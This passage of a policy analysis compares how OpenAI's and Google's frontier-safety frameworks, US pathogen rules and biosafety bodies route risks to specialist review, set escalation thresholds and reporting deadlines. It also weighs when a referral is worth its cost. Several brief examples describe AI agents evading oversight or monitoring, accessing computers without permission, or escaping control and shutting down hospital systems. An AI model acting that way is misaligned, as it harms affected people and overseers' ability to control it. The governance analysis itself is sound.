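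When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final determination. This is sensible because the specialists are better placed to judge than the product team, but it helps only if someone notices that the case is unclear and tells the SAG. The framework does not specify who does the first sorting. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning, but not decisions that a launch did not need to go there. Under the framework, OpenAI's staff do not have to provide anything like a researcher's negative attestation.

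Once a model is in scope, staff run automated tests with passing levels they set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and they give it the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the results as a lower limit on what the model can do, since people often find ways to make a model do more after its release.

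The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a closer study, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. In deciding, it considers both the test scores and how good the tests were.

The group may still be unsure after all this. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. A few weeks later, with more evidence, it confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra*, its first at that level. Acting on doubt will produce some over-referral, but it makes under-referral less likely, which is probably the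 right trade when the tests are this uncertain. The Preparedness Framework does not make this a general rule, though, so it depends on the judgment of whoever is in charge.

### Who has the last word at OpenAI

If a model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm might happen, which measures would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. Under the framework, the group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. Its recommendations must reduce the risk with as little disruption to the company as possible.

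At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. OpenAI states this explicitly to make clear that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a launch by delaying its advice. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decision when it needs one.

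The SAG makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model, but it only advises on whether OpenAI releases it. OpenAI's leadership can approve a release the group advised against or block one it supported, whereas university officials cannot approve a study that an IRB has rejected.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the leadership and can review its decisions and demand reports. The framework gives the power to reverse a decision or order a different course to the board, not specifically to the committee. It doesn't require either of them to see a decision before launch. After a late reversal, OpenAI could still switch off a model that people use through its servers, but the reversal would do very little if the company had already released the model's weights.

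Employees can report suspected violations of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details. An engineer who suspects that a launch skipped the SAG could therefore find out by asking for this summary.

### OpenAI's legal framework and its incident process

The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the older framework excludes, and nuclear threats and loss of control,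 which the older framework treats largely as research topics.

Under the newer framework, companies are responsible, and the only named decision-makers are boards and a few senior officials. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board of directors oversees these risks for EU purposes, is responsible for complying with the European code. It is less clear who inside OpenAI would decide that a particular launch carries too great a risk of manipulation. The SAG's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk, but for more detail on launch decisions OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover manipulation.

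The legal framework also has a different process for changes, which the legal department runs. The SAG, the executives, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, security, compliance and legal affairs may all propose changes, and the legal department determines which ones OpenAI needs to make. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight. This process makes sense for a document about legal compliance, but lawyers could add risks to the framework's list while the SAG's own list stays the same.

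A concern that arises after a launch follows a different route. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for this. Suppose a customer writes to support that an OpenAI agent got into a computer it had no permission to use. OpenAI expects to hear of incidents through support tickets like this one, automated monitoring, its own employees, regulators and the press. Under the plan, staff assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams. Other teams then investigate the cause and contain the damage, and staff check whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

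OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and the customer's complaint could fall under either. The framework does not specify which plan applies when both fit, who judges the severity, or how severe an incident must be before it is reported to the SAG. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track that lets the SAG consider an urgent report when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, and OpenAI promises to re-examine safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are failing. But neither document connects the incident plan to the fast track. A support worker has to recognize that the ticket is more than a complaint about a faulty product, and the published rules then give little guidance on where it goes.

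### How Google divides its reviews

Google decides how to route reviews mainly by whether they concern a model or an application. A model is the underlying AI, such as Gemini 3, and an application is a product that uses it, such as a browser that can fill in forms. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reviews and approves model releases. Applications go through the company's launch systems, central reviews by risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application.

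Under this arrangement, nobody has to decide whether a new model raises an ordinary or a catastrophic concern before sending it to the forum, because every model launch goes there. But someone reviewing an application may find a risk that the model's reviewers never considered, and the report does not describe how that concern would reach them.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The council advises the board and management on the long-term benefits and risks of AGI, including technical safety and security. Judging by its description, it makes recommendations about broad questions and doesn't review individual launches, since it has no stated power to approve or stop a particular model.

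The rules for severe risks are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. It covers four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- machine learning research and misalignment, where the fear is that AI speeds up AI research too much or escapes human control

Google's staff identify possible risks from research, internal expertise and the features of its models, and then judge which could become significant or severe. Google does not set out a list of criteria for this judgment like OpenAI's five. Its approach is more flexible, which may be why its framework includes manipulation and nuclear threats while OpenAI's Tracked Categories do not. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because they can only ask why the staff judged a risk as they did, not which criterion it fails, as they can with OpenAI.

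### Google's critical and tracked capability levels

Google's most important thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities needed to cause it. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) made its definitions of these levels more precise to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for potential harm that is significant but not severe. Of the two levels so far, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The other, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, applies when a model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that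 Google cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

Google's new tier resembles the "potential DGOF" category in US research policy, because it gives reviewers a way to handle cases that are worrying but fall short of the worst. A model at either level needs a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. At a Critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining severe risk is acceptable. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its Preparedness Framework because they played no part in its decisions. Unlike those levels, Google's new tier triggers a required assessment.

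Google assesses every new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, other than small releases to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff start with a quicker check after each round of further training, looking at the model's size, origins and scores on general tests. They order a full assessment if the new version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the reasons for thinking the model acceptable. They may also run the quick check on models that are not at the frontier.

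Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the Critical levels so that a model doesn't reach a Critical level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and makes a response plan. The plan may add safeguards, or Google may raise the threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the Critical level. Raising it could correct a threshold that was set too low, or it could suppress a valid warning. The framework doesn't require an outside opinion before the change.

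The first level for AI research is hard to use as a warning, because a model reaches it only after people have used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google partly makes up for this by using what it knows about its own research pace, which is evidence that no outside evaluator would have.

"The appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached a Critical or Tracked level. Google's framework does not identify this function further, and its glossary does not define the term. The one-paragraph governance section mentions responsibilities at all levels of the organization and legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but does not describe the procedures or name a committee.

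The Launch Review forum is a reasonable guess for external releases, since it approves them, but neither Google document confirms this. Google may have kept the wording general because companies reorganize often, and a framework that names a committee goes out of date when the committee changes. But outsiders cannot tell from this wording whether the people who accept a severe risk are independent of the people who want to launch. OpenAI's appendix is at least clear that the CEO decides.

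### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, and rules that apply only from launch may miss that use. Google requires the residual risk review for internal use only in its category for AI research and misalignment, and only for high-risk uses, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it requires the review only for external releases. Google considers background checks and limits on access enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model.

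OpenAI's rules for internal use depend on the type of capability. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to get around the company's monitoring. A model rated High in biology must have tight security, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before an external release.

Both companies plausibly assume that their own staff are unlikely to build a biological weapon. That assumption does not cover an AI agent, which may already have access to the company's computers without having gone through a background check. The only protection in that case is that someone has classified the agent's use as high-risk, and neither framework specifies who makes that classification.

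### Where two products would go

Suppose each company wants to connect an existing model to automated laboratory equipment so that customers can run experiments by describing them. At OpenAI, this would probably count as a significant change in how it offers the model, so the SAG would see it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes a model that can use connected equipment to produce a dangerous agent without human help.

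At Google, the same product would count as an application and go to the application reviews. Under the framework, a new version of the model triggers a new assessment, but here the model hasn't changed. Google tries to anticipate this by testing models with tools and software that people are likely to add. If the testers thought of laboratory equipment, the forum would have considered the risk when it approved the model. Otherwise, someone in the application review would have to notice the risk and know whom to report it to.

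Now suppose the product is a chatbot that gives emotional support to teenagers, built on the same model. Google would again use its application reviews, and it promises stricter protections for users under 18. At OpenAI, the product would probably go to the other safety teams rather than the SAG, because emotional support has no connection to weapons, hacking or AI research. Both companies would use ordinary review, which seems right given what anyone knows about the product before launch.

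| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies? | The SAG judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and settles doubtful coverage. The framework does not name who sorts launches first. | Staff test models against the capability levels. The framework does not name the team. |
| Who decides? | The CEO or a person the CEO designates. The board may reverse the decision. | The Launch Review forum approves model releases. An unnamed "governance function" accepts severe risks. |
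| What happens to risks out of scope? | Some become Research Categories. Other teams handle the rest through usage policies, monitoring and enforcement. | Google's general AI safety practices and application reviews cover them. |

OpenAI may soon change how it decides. The current Preparedness Framework, written in April 2025, does not specify safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, when Astra was suspected of having reached it, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a revision would cover training as well as deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated from 2023. Astra was classified as Critical two weeks later. No revised framework seems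 to have appeared by early December, so the SAG is apparently still using the 2025 categories.

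## How high should the threshold for escalation be?

An escalation threshold is the level of severity, likelihood or capability at which a concern must go to a higher or more specialized body. Setting it too high leaves dangerous projects with reviewers who are not looking for catastrophes, while setting it too low takes up specialists' time with projects that don't need them. Published thresholds are hard to compare because some are set as a number of deaths, some as a verbal description of how likely the harm must be, and some only as a deadline for reporting it. The documents also don't show how many unnecessary reviews their drafters would accept to catch one dangerous project. That number can be calculated with a simple formula from medicine, which gives lower thresholds than most people would guess.

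### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

OpenAI uses two numerical definitions of severe harm. Under its Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows Californian and European law, covers any material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident.

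If an attacker used an AI model to help plan a chemical release that killed 500 people, the Frontier Governance Framework would cover the event, because the death toll is ten times its threshold. The Preparedness Framework would cover it only if the dead and gravely injured together numbered in the thousands. They might, since a release that kills 500 people could easily injure several thousand more.

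The two documents are even further apart on money. The limits in the Frontier Governance Framework work out to $20 million per death ($1 billion / 50). If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the limits in the Preparedness Framework work out to $100 million per death. A purely economic disaster therefore has to be very large to count under the Preparedness Framework. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. An AI-assisted attack that cost as much would be ten times the lower limit and about a twentieth of the higher one.

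The gap between these numbers matters less for product launches than it might seem, because OpenAI uses the severity figure mainly to choose which kinds of risk to watch and judges individual models by their capability levels. In biology, the two documents describe those levels in almost the same words. A model that helps a novice make a known biological threat meets the capability threshold in both, whether the resulting outbreak would kill 500 people or 50,000, and no test of the model could distinguish those outcomes.

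The lower figure should matter more for harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. But OpenAI has not yet set risk tiers for manipulation, and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The lower figure is also useful after an incident, when investigators can count the deaths.

OpenAI says its higher bar is meant to ensure that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. This division is sensible if the other teams treat a possible 500-death event as seriously as it deserves, but the framework has no rules for how they should handle one.

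Other drafters have chosen numbers in between. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for companies that want to follow the European Union's code of practice. The template's tier for chemical and biological weapons begins at more than 100 deaths. METR left radiological weapons out of that tier because it expected them to kill relatively few people, so the threshold also determined which weapons the tier covered. The code doesn't prescribe these tiers, and METR doesn't present them as ideal.

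US pathogen policy has never used a death toll as its threshold. Under the 2017 rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens, a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be "highly virulent". In 2024, the government lowered the second requirement to probably causing moderate to severe disease or death. The July 2026 policy uses "significant negative societal consequences", which depend on both how many people die and how well the society can cope. Five hundred extra deaths in one week in a small city could overwhelm its hospitals, which is one of the policy's own examples, while the same number spread over a year would barely show in national statistics.

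| Document | Severity threshold | Does it cover an event with 500 deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only if injuries or economic losses raise the total enough |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, from a single incident | Yes |
| METR's example tier for chemical and biological weapons | More than 100 deaths | Yes, if such a weapon caused it |
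| July 2026 US policy | Significant negative societal consequences | Depends on the disruption |

A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a verbal one only when someone can estimate the toll. Before a launch or an experiment, that estimate may be little more than a guess, so a committee applying a threshold of "more than 50 deaths" may have no more information than one applying "serious harm to society".

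### How likely does the harm have to be?

From 2017, agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to refer a proposal for department-level review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that HHS had given the agencies no standard for interpreting this phrase, which allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". HHS therefore could not be sure that the agencies were referring every proposal that needed review.

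By September 2022, HHS had reviewed only three proposals, according to GAO (2023). All three concerned influenza and came from the same NIH institute, and two were older projects that had been waiting since the government paused funding for such work in 2014. NIH had identified 21 projects or awards that fell under that pause. The pause had its own definition and covered a few named viruses, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and the gap doesn't mean that 18 dangerous projects escaped review. It does show how much the number of referrals can depend on the threshold's wording.

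The 2024 policy finally defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that people with relevant expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident that it would happen, but the definition excluded experiments whose dangerous outcome was "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Ten months later, HHS told GAO that it was still working on a standard.

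In the July 2026 policy, the U.S. Government kept both sentences of the 2024 definition almost word for word but attached them to a different phrase, "has the potential". Oddly, that phrase doesn't appear in the policy's definitions of its two main categories, which use "could potentially result" for potential DGOF and "a substantial risk" for DGOF. A reader can reasonably assume that "could potentially" also means a non-trivial likelihood. The policy doesn't define "substantial", although the funding ban partly depends on that word.

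Suppose a team wants to know why a certain cattle virus never infects people, and plans to grow it in human cells to see whether it adapts. A change in the species that an agent can infect is one of the seven outcomes. Two virologists read the proposal and both put the chance of adaptation at 3%, but they disagree about how to describe that chance. The first thinks 3% is far from trivial when the result could be a new human disease, and classifies the project as potential DGOF. The second thinks a 3% chance makes adaptation highly unlikely, and classifies the project as neither.

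The two virologists might also be judging different things, the first the whole project and the second a single experiment. If the team will test 20 strains, and each has an independent 3% chance of adapting, the chance that at least one adapts is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. The policy's definition of likelihood refers to both "research" and "experiments" and does not specify which to use.

US intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem by attaching numbers to words. Their analytic standards define "very unlikely" or "highly improbable" as a chance of 5% to 20%, and "remote" as 1% to 5%. A biologist who used that scale would agree with the second virologist. She would also exclude an experiment with a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous result, which the drafters surely did not intend.

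Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the 2026 wording will complicate the rules, according to the news report that the Society of Environmental Journalists excerpted. The agencies' guidance could give numerical ranges, or at least worked examples. Another option is a limit that researchers can measure in the laboratory, like the one on viral growth that NIH once included in a grant to the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance.

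### How soon must someone report an incident?

Once an incident has happened, its likelihood is no longer in question, and the law sets reporting deadlines instead. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), approved by the governor on September 29, 2025, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The deadline is 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* also explains.

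New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, sets different deadlines for different types of harm. The current NIH guidelines require biological laboratories to report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and certain exposures immediately.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
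|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
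| NIH guidelines | 30 days, or immediately for overt exposures at biosafety level 2 and overt or potential exposures at levels 3 and 4 |
| July 2026 US policy | 24 hours if the work may have become DGOF research |

NIH in effect sets a lower reporting threshold for more dangerous laboratories. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and rise with the danger of the work. A researcher at level 2 must report an exposure immediately only if it was obvious, for instance after a needle stick. At level 3 or 4, a researcher must immediately report even a possible exposure.

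Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital's computers. If patients are in immediate danger, the developer has 24 hours to report in California. It has two days under the EU code if the damage is serious and irreversible, and 72 hours in New York. A company that operates in all three places will probably work to the shortest deadline, since it needs the same facts for each report.

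An incident can be reportable without being a catastrophe. In California, reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A low threshold makes sense for reporting because filing a report is much less burdensome than holding back a launch, and because near misses are some of the only data on rare disasters.

Still, a deadline helps only if someone recognizes the incident. California's deadline runs from discovery, but a company might argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until its staff have confirmed what happened. Laboratories face similar uncertainty because current NIH rules leave researchers to decide which problems are significant. NIH has proposed to reduce it by listing reportable events, including any incident at level 3 or 4 and any release that could put the community at risk.

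### When is a referral worth making?

Suppose p is the probability that a project belongs in catastrophic risk review. A needless referral costs C. A justified referral saves B, after subtracting the cost of the review. On average, referring the project gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when:

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C/(B + C)

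Doctors have used this reasoning since the 1970s. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed it for medicine and extended it in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). They imagined a doctor who does not know whether a patient has a disease, and a treatment that helps the sick but harms the healthy. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold set by the harm and the benefit. If the treatment is safe and the disease is deadly, the threshold can be far below 50%.

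For routing, suppose C is $20,000. This would pay five committee members and a researcher $150 an hour for 20 hours each, with $2,000 left for administration. Suppose B is $20 million. The formula gives 20,000 / 20,020,000, or about 0.1%. An organization with these costs should refer a project even if it is 99.8% sure that the project does not need catastrophic risk review.

B is much smaller than the cost of the catastrophe, because most dangerous projects would end harmlessly even without a review. If a disaster would cost $200 billion and the review reduces its probability by one in 10,000, B is $20 million. The referral threshold is higher for less severe accidents. At $20 million per death, an accident that kills 500 people costs $10 billion. With the same reduction in probability, B would be $1 million and the threshold would rise to about 2%.

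Therefore, no fixed phrase about likelihood can be right for every project. A 1% chance of the worst result may be too small to justify a review if that result is a local accident, but ten times higher than needed if it is a pandemic.

The formula also works if p is the chance that an experiment produces a dangerous result, as long as B is the saving from reviewing such an experiment. With the figures above, an experiment with a 0.2% chance of creating a pandemic pathogen should go to review. Most experts would call a 0.2% chance highly unlikely, and the 2026 policy excludes highly unlikely outcomes. If B is close to $20 million, the policy's likelihood threshold is too high for the worst outcomes.

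### What happens when dangerous projects are rare

Suppose an organization has 10,000 projects, of which 10 need catastrophic risk review. A screening questionnaire catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

The screen catches 9 of the 10 and misses 1. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 ordinary projects, which is about 500. Only 9 of the roughly 509 referrals are justified, or under 2%, so a dean who saw these figures might conclude that the screen was useless.

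But a flagged project has about a 1.8% chance of needing review, nearly 18 times the 0.1% threshold. The 500 needless referrals cost $10 million, and the 9 justified ones save $180 million. The screen also clears about 9,500 projects, only one of which needs review. A cleared project therefore has about a 0.01% chance of needing review, well below the threshold, so the organization is right not to refer it.

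| Approach | Dangerous projects reviewed | Needless referrals | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Refer flagged projects | 9 | About 500 | About $170 million |
| Refer everything | 10 | 9,990 | About $0.2 million |

Referring every project barely breaks even, because the share of projects that are dangerous, 0.1%, is almost equal to the threshold. Nearly all the benefit comes from the screen, even though most of the projects it flags are not dangerous.

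Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper dealt with a similar choice, in which the doctor can first order an imperfect test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above a higher one. By the same method, a questionnaire that costs $100 per project is worth using when between about 0.006% and 0.9% of projects are dangerous. Above 0.9%, missing one in ten dangerous projects is too expensive, so every project should go straight to the committee. A large university and a laboratory that works only on pandemic flu could therefore need different rules.

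### Where the formula stops helping

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows B. It depends on the size of a disaster that has not happened and on how much a review would reduce its probability. Estimates of either could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the threshold depends on both.

| B, with C at $20,000 | Refer when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% |
| $200,000 | 9% |
| $2 million | 1% |
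| $20 million | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 0.0001% |

In the top row of the table, the organization in the example should ignore its screen, and in the bottom row it should refer every project, including those the screen cleared. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a value of B that produces it.

The formula can still narrow an argument. The benefit of the 9 justified referrals exceeds the cost of the 500 needless ones as long as B is above about $1.1 million, so a dean who wants to stop reviewing flagged projects would have to argue that catching a dangerous project is worth less than that. Debating that value is more useful than debating whether 1.8% is a high rate of justified referrals.

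The probability p is also uncertain. The example assumes that 10 projects are dangerous and that the screen catches 9, but a real organization would see only the flagged projects. The organization's figures would look the same if the screen had missed 50 other dangerous projects. To find out, someone would have to review a sample of the projects that the screen cleared.

C can also be large. A three-month delay does little harm to an ordinary study, but delaying a vaccine that long during an epidemic could lead to deaths. HHS officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged pathogen such as the virus that causes COVID-19 to the federal list of tightly controlled agents would impede the public health response. Testing and treatment facilities would have faced more reporting and inspections, and the law allowed HHS to waive those requirements for only 60 days. If a needless referral costs $2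 million instead of $20,000, and B is still $20 million, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 9%, so a flagged project with a 1.8% chance of needing review would no longer qualify for referral.

The formula treats each referral separately, which assumes the committee can always take one more case. When the committee's time is limited, a higher threshold can catch more dangerous projects than a lower one. Suppose it can review only 100 projects a year and picks them at random from the 509 that the screen flagged. On average, it will review fewer than 2 of the 9 dangerous ones. A stricter screen that catches only 60% of dangerous projects but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the rest would send about 56 cases, including 6 dangerous ones, and the committee could review them all.

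Reviewing a random case from the 509 has a 1.8% chance of saving $20 million, so each place on the committee's agenda is worth about $350,000 on average. A needless referral that displaces one of these cases costs that amount in addition to the $20,000 of staff time. Ranking the flagged projects by risk would help, but only if someone can tell which are riskier before the full review.

Reviewers may also become less careful when nearly everything they see is harmless. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The effect on a committee could be much smaller, because its members discuss a protocol for hours rather than scanning an image for a few seconds, and they have more reason to be careful than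 volunteers in an experiment.

If it were the same size, though, the calculation would change. A committee that missed 7% of the dangerous projects referred to it would recognize 8.4 of the 9 on average, and one that missed 30% would recognize 6.3. The difference is worth about $41 million, four times the cost of the needless reviews.

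## How often do researchers and committees classify a project wrongly?

The screen in the earlier example was assumed to catch 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for a real system of catastrophic risk review. Researchers have instead asked biosafety staff about their own workplaces, counted how many projects screeners flag, and given several experts the same project to see whether they agree. Only audits of institutional review board (IRB) decisions come close to measuring an error rate, and those concern ordinary ethics review.

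### What biosafety staff know about their own workplaces

In March and April 2024, Gillum, Tran and colleagues sent a survey to 1,096 members of a biosafety association and contacts for institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), who are the people most likely to hear about a dangerous project (*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, 2024). About half replied, including 520 who worked in the United States.

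The survey asked whether the respondent's workplace did research subject to the 2014 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC). Of the 407 people who answered, 126 said yes, 231 said no and 50 (12%) did not know. On a question about research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, 44 of 361 (also 12%) did not know.

These answers measure awareness, and an unaware respondent has not necessarily misclassified a project. A biosafety officer at a large university may not know because a colleague on the institutional review entity (IRE) handles dual-use questions. The 231 people who said no could also be wrong, since Gillum and colleagues could not check the projects.

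About 45% of respondents (134 of 300) said their workplace went further than the policy required and reviewed experiments for dual-use risk outside its 15 agents and seven effects. This was more common in academia (93 of 180) than in commercial organizations (7 of 25). Respondents from one-person biosafety teams reported such reviews less often (20%) than those from teams of five or more (56%). These are shares of people, not institutions, and several respondents may have worked at the same place. The survey results don't cover what the extra reviews found, so they can't show whether the reviews were over-referral or caught dangerous work that the policy's list left out.

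Biosafety means preventing accidents, and biosecurity means preventing theft and misuse. Of the 295 people who described how they divided their time, 205 spent roughly three quarters or more on biosafety, and only 17 spent that much on biosecurity. Academic respondents also rated funding for DURC oversight at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the legally required oversight of the federal list of tightly controlled agents. So the people a worried researcher would probably ask first mostly specialize in preventing accidents. This is a reason to expect mistakes about misuse, but these figures don't measure how often they happen.

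### What a low count of flagged projects means

Screeners flag very little. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects figures from journals and funders, and *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes two screening studies by investigators at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| What people screened | Number screened | Number flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
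| Manuscripts at the American Society for Microbiology's journals, after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | 0.02% |
| Biological submissions to the Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0.04% |
| Annual progress reports to NIH, 2009 | 3,444 | About 100 | 2.9% |
| Registrations with NIH's own IBC, 2004–2008 | 734 | About 12 | 1.6% |

Few of the flags led to action. The Nature journals rejected none of their 28 flagged papers over dual-use concerns. When the NIH team looked more closely at the dozen registrations, it concluded that nobody could readily use the results to harm the public. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down because the science was not good enough.

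Screeners may flag few projects because dangerous ones are rare, which is consistent with the NIH registrations, or because they miss most of them. The 28 papers that editors flagged among 74,000 Nature submissions fit either explanation. If 30 of the submissions had real dual-use potential, the editors caught nearly all of them. If the share was 2.9%, as in the NIH progress reports, there were about 2,100 such papers and the editors caught about 1% of them. But the 2.9% is only an initial screening result under a loose definition, so it may be much too high for journals.

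Some evidence points to poor detection. Holtcamp also describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use without ever having heard the term, and another apparently thought that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. An editor who doesn't know what dual use means will report no cases, even if some arrive. Rappert adds that the United States spent billions more on biodefense research after 2001, much of it on work likely to cause concern, yet the number of flagged projects hardly changed.

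Low counts can also lead to more low counts. Rappert describes how the US government's biosecurity advisers expected few projects to qualify as DURC, based on the small numbers up to 2007, and concluded that a researcher's initial assessment should not take much time. A quick assessment is likely to find fewer cases, which would seem to confirm that few exist.

The federal figures are similarly ambiguous. By September 2022, HHS had reviewed three proposals under its 2017 rules, and GAO found that two of them involved making a pathogen more transmissible. But in Gillum and colleagues' survey, 64 respondents from at least 49 institutions reported that their institutions did research on enhanced pandemic pathogens.

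The gap may mean that HHS missed most of the work it should have reviewed, or that some of the reported work fell outside its rules. The survey asked about research that "may generate" such a pathogen, whereas the 2017 rules used the narrower phrase "reasonably anticipated", so a cautious respondent could say yes about a project that HHS would have excluded. Also, 23 of the 64 worked at private institutions, and the rules did not apply to work without federal money. Gillum and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

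Better government data would help show how often projects are misclassified. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS tells other federal bodies how many of its projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens, but does not report this more widely. Outsiders therefore know that three proposals reached the department's reviewers, but have no reliable figure for how many could have been sent to them.

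### How far experts agree about the same project

If a project has a correct classification and two qualified reviewers classify it differently, at least one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement can therefore be used to calculate a minimum error rate, even when nobody knows the correct classifications.

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess real projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. There were four projects:

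- using insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria
- building proteins from amino acids outside the standard genetic code
- helping a fungus evade the immune defenses of cockroaches
- making bacteria produce psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms

Reviewers read a packet of four to eight pages on each project they assessed, worked through questions adapted from the US government's guide to DURC, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project, and on two projects their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The team had expected experts to disagree with one another less than students did, because experts share more knowledge and experience, but found no evidence that they did.

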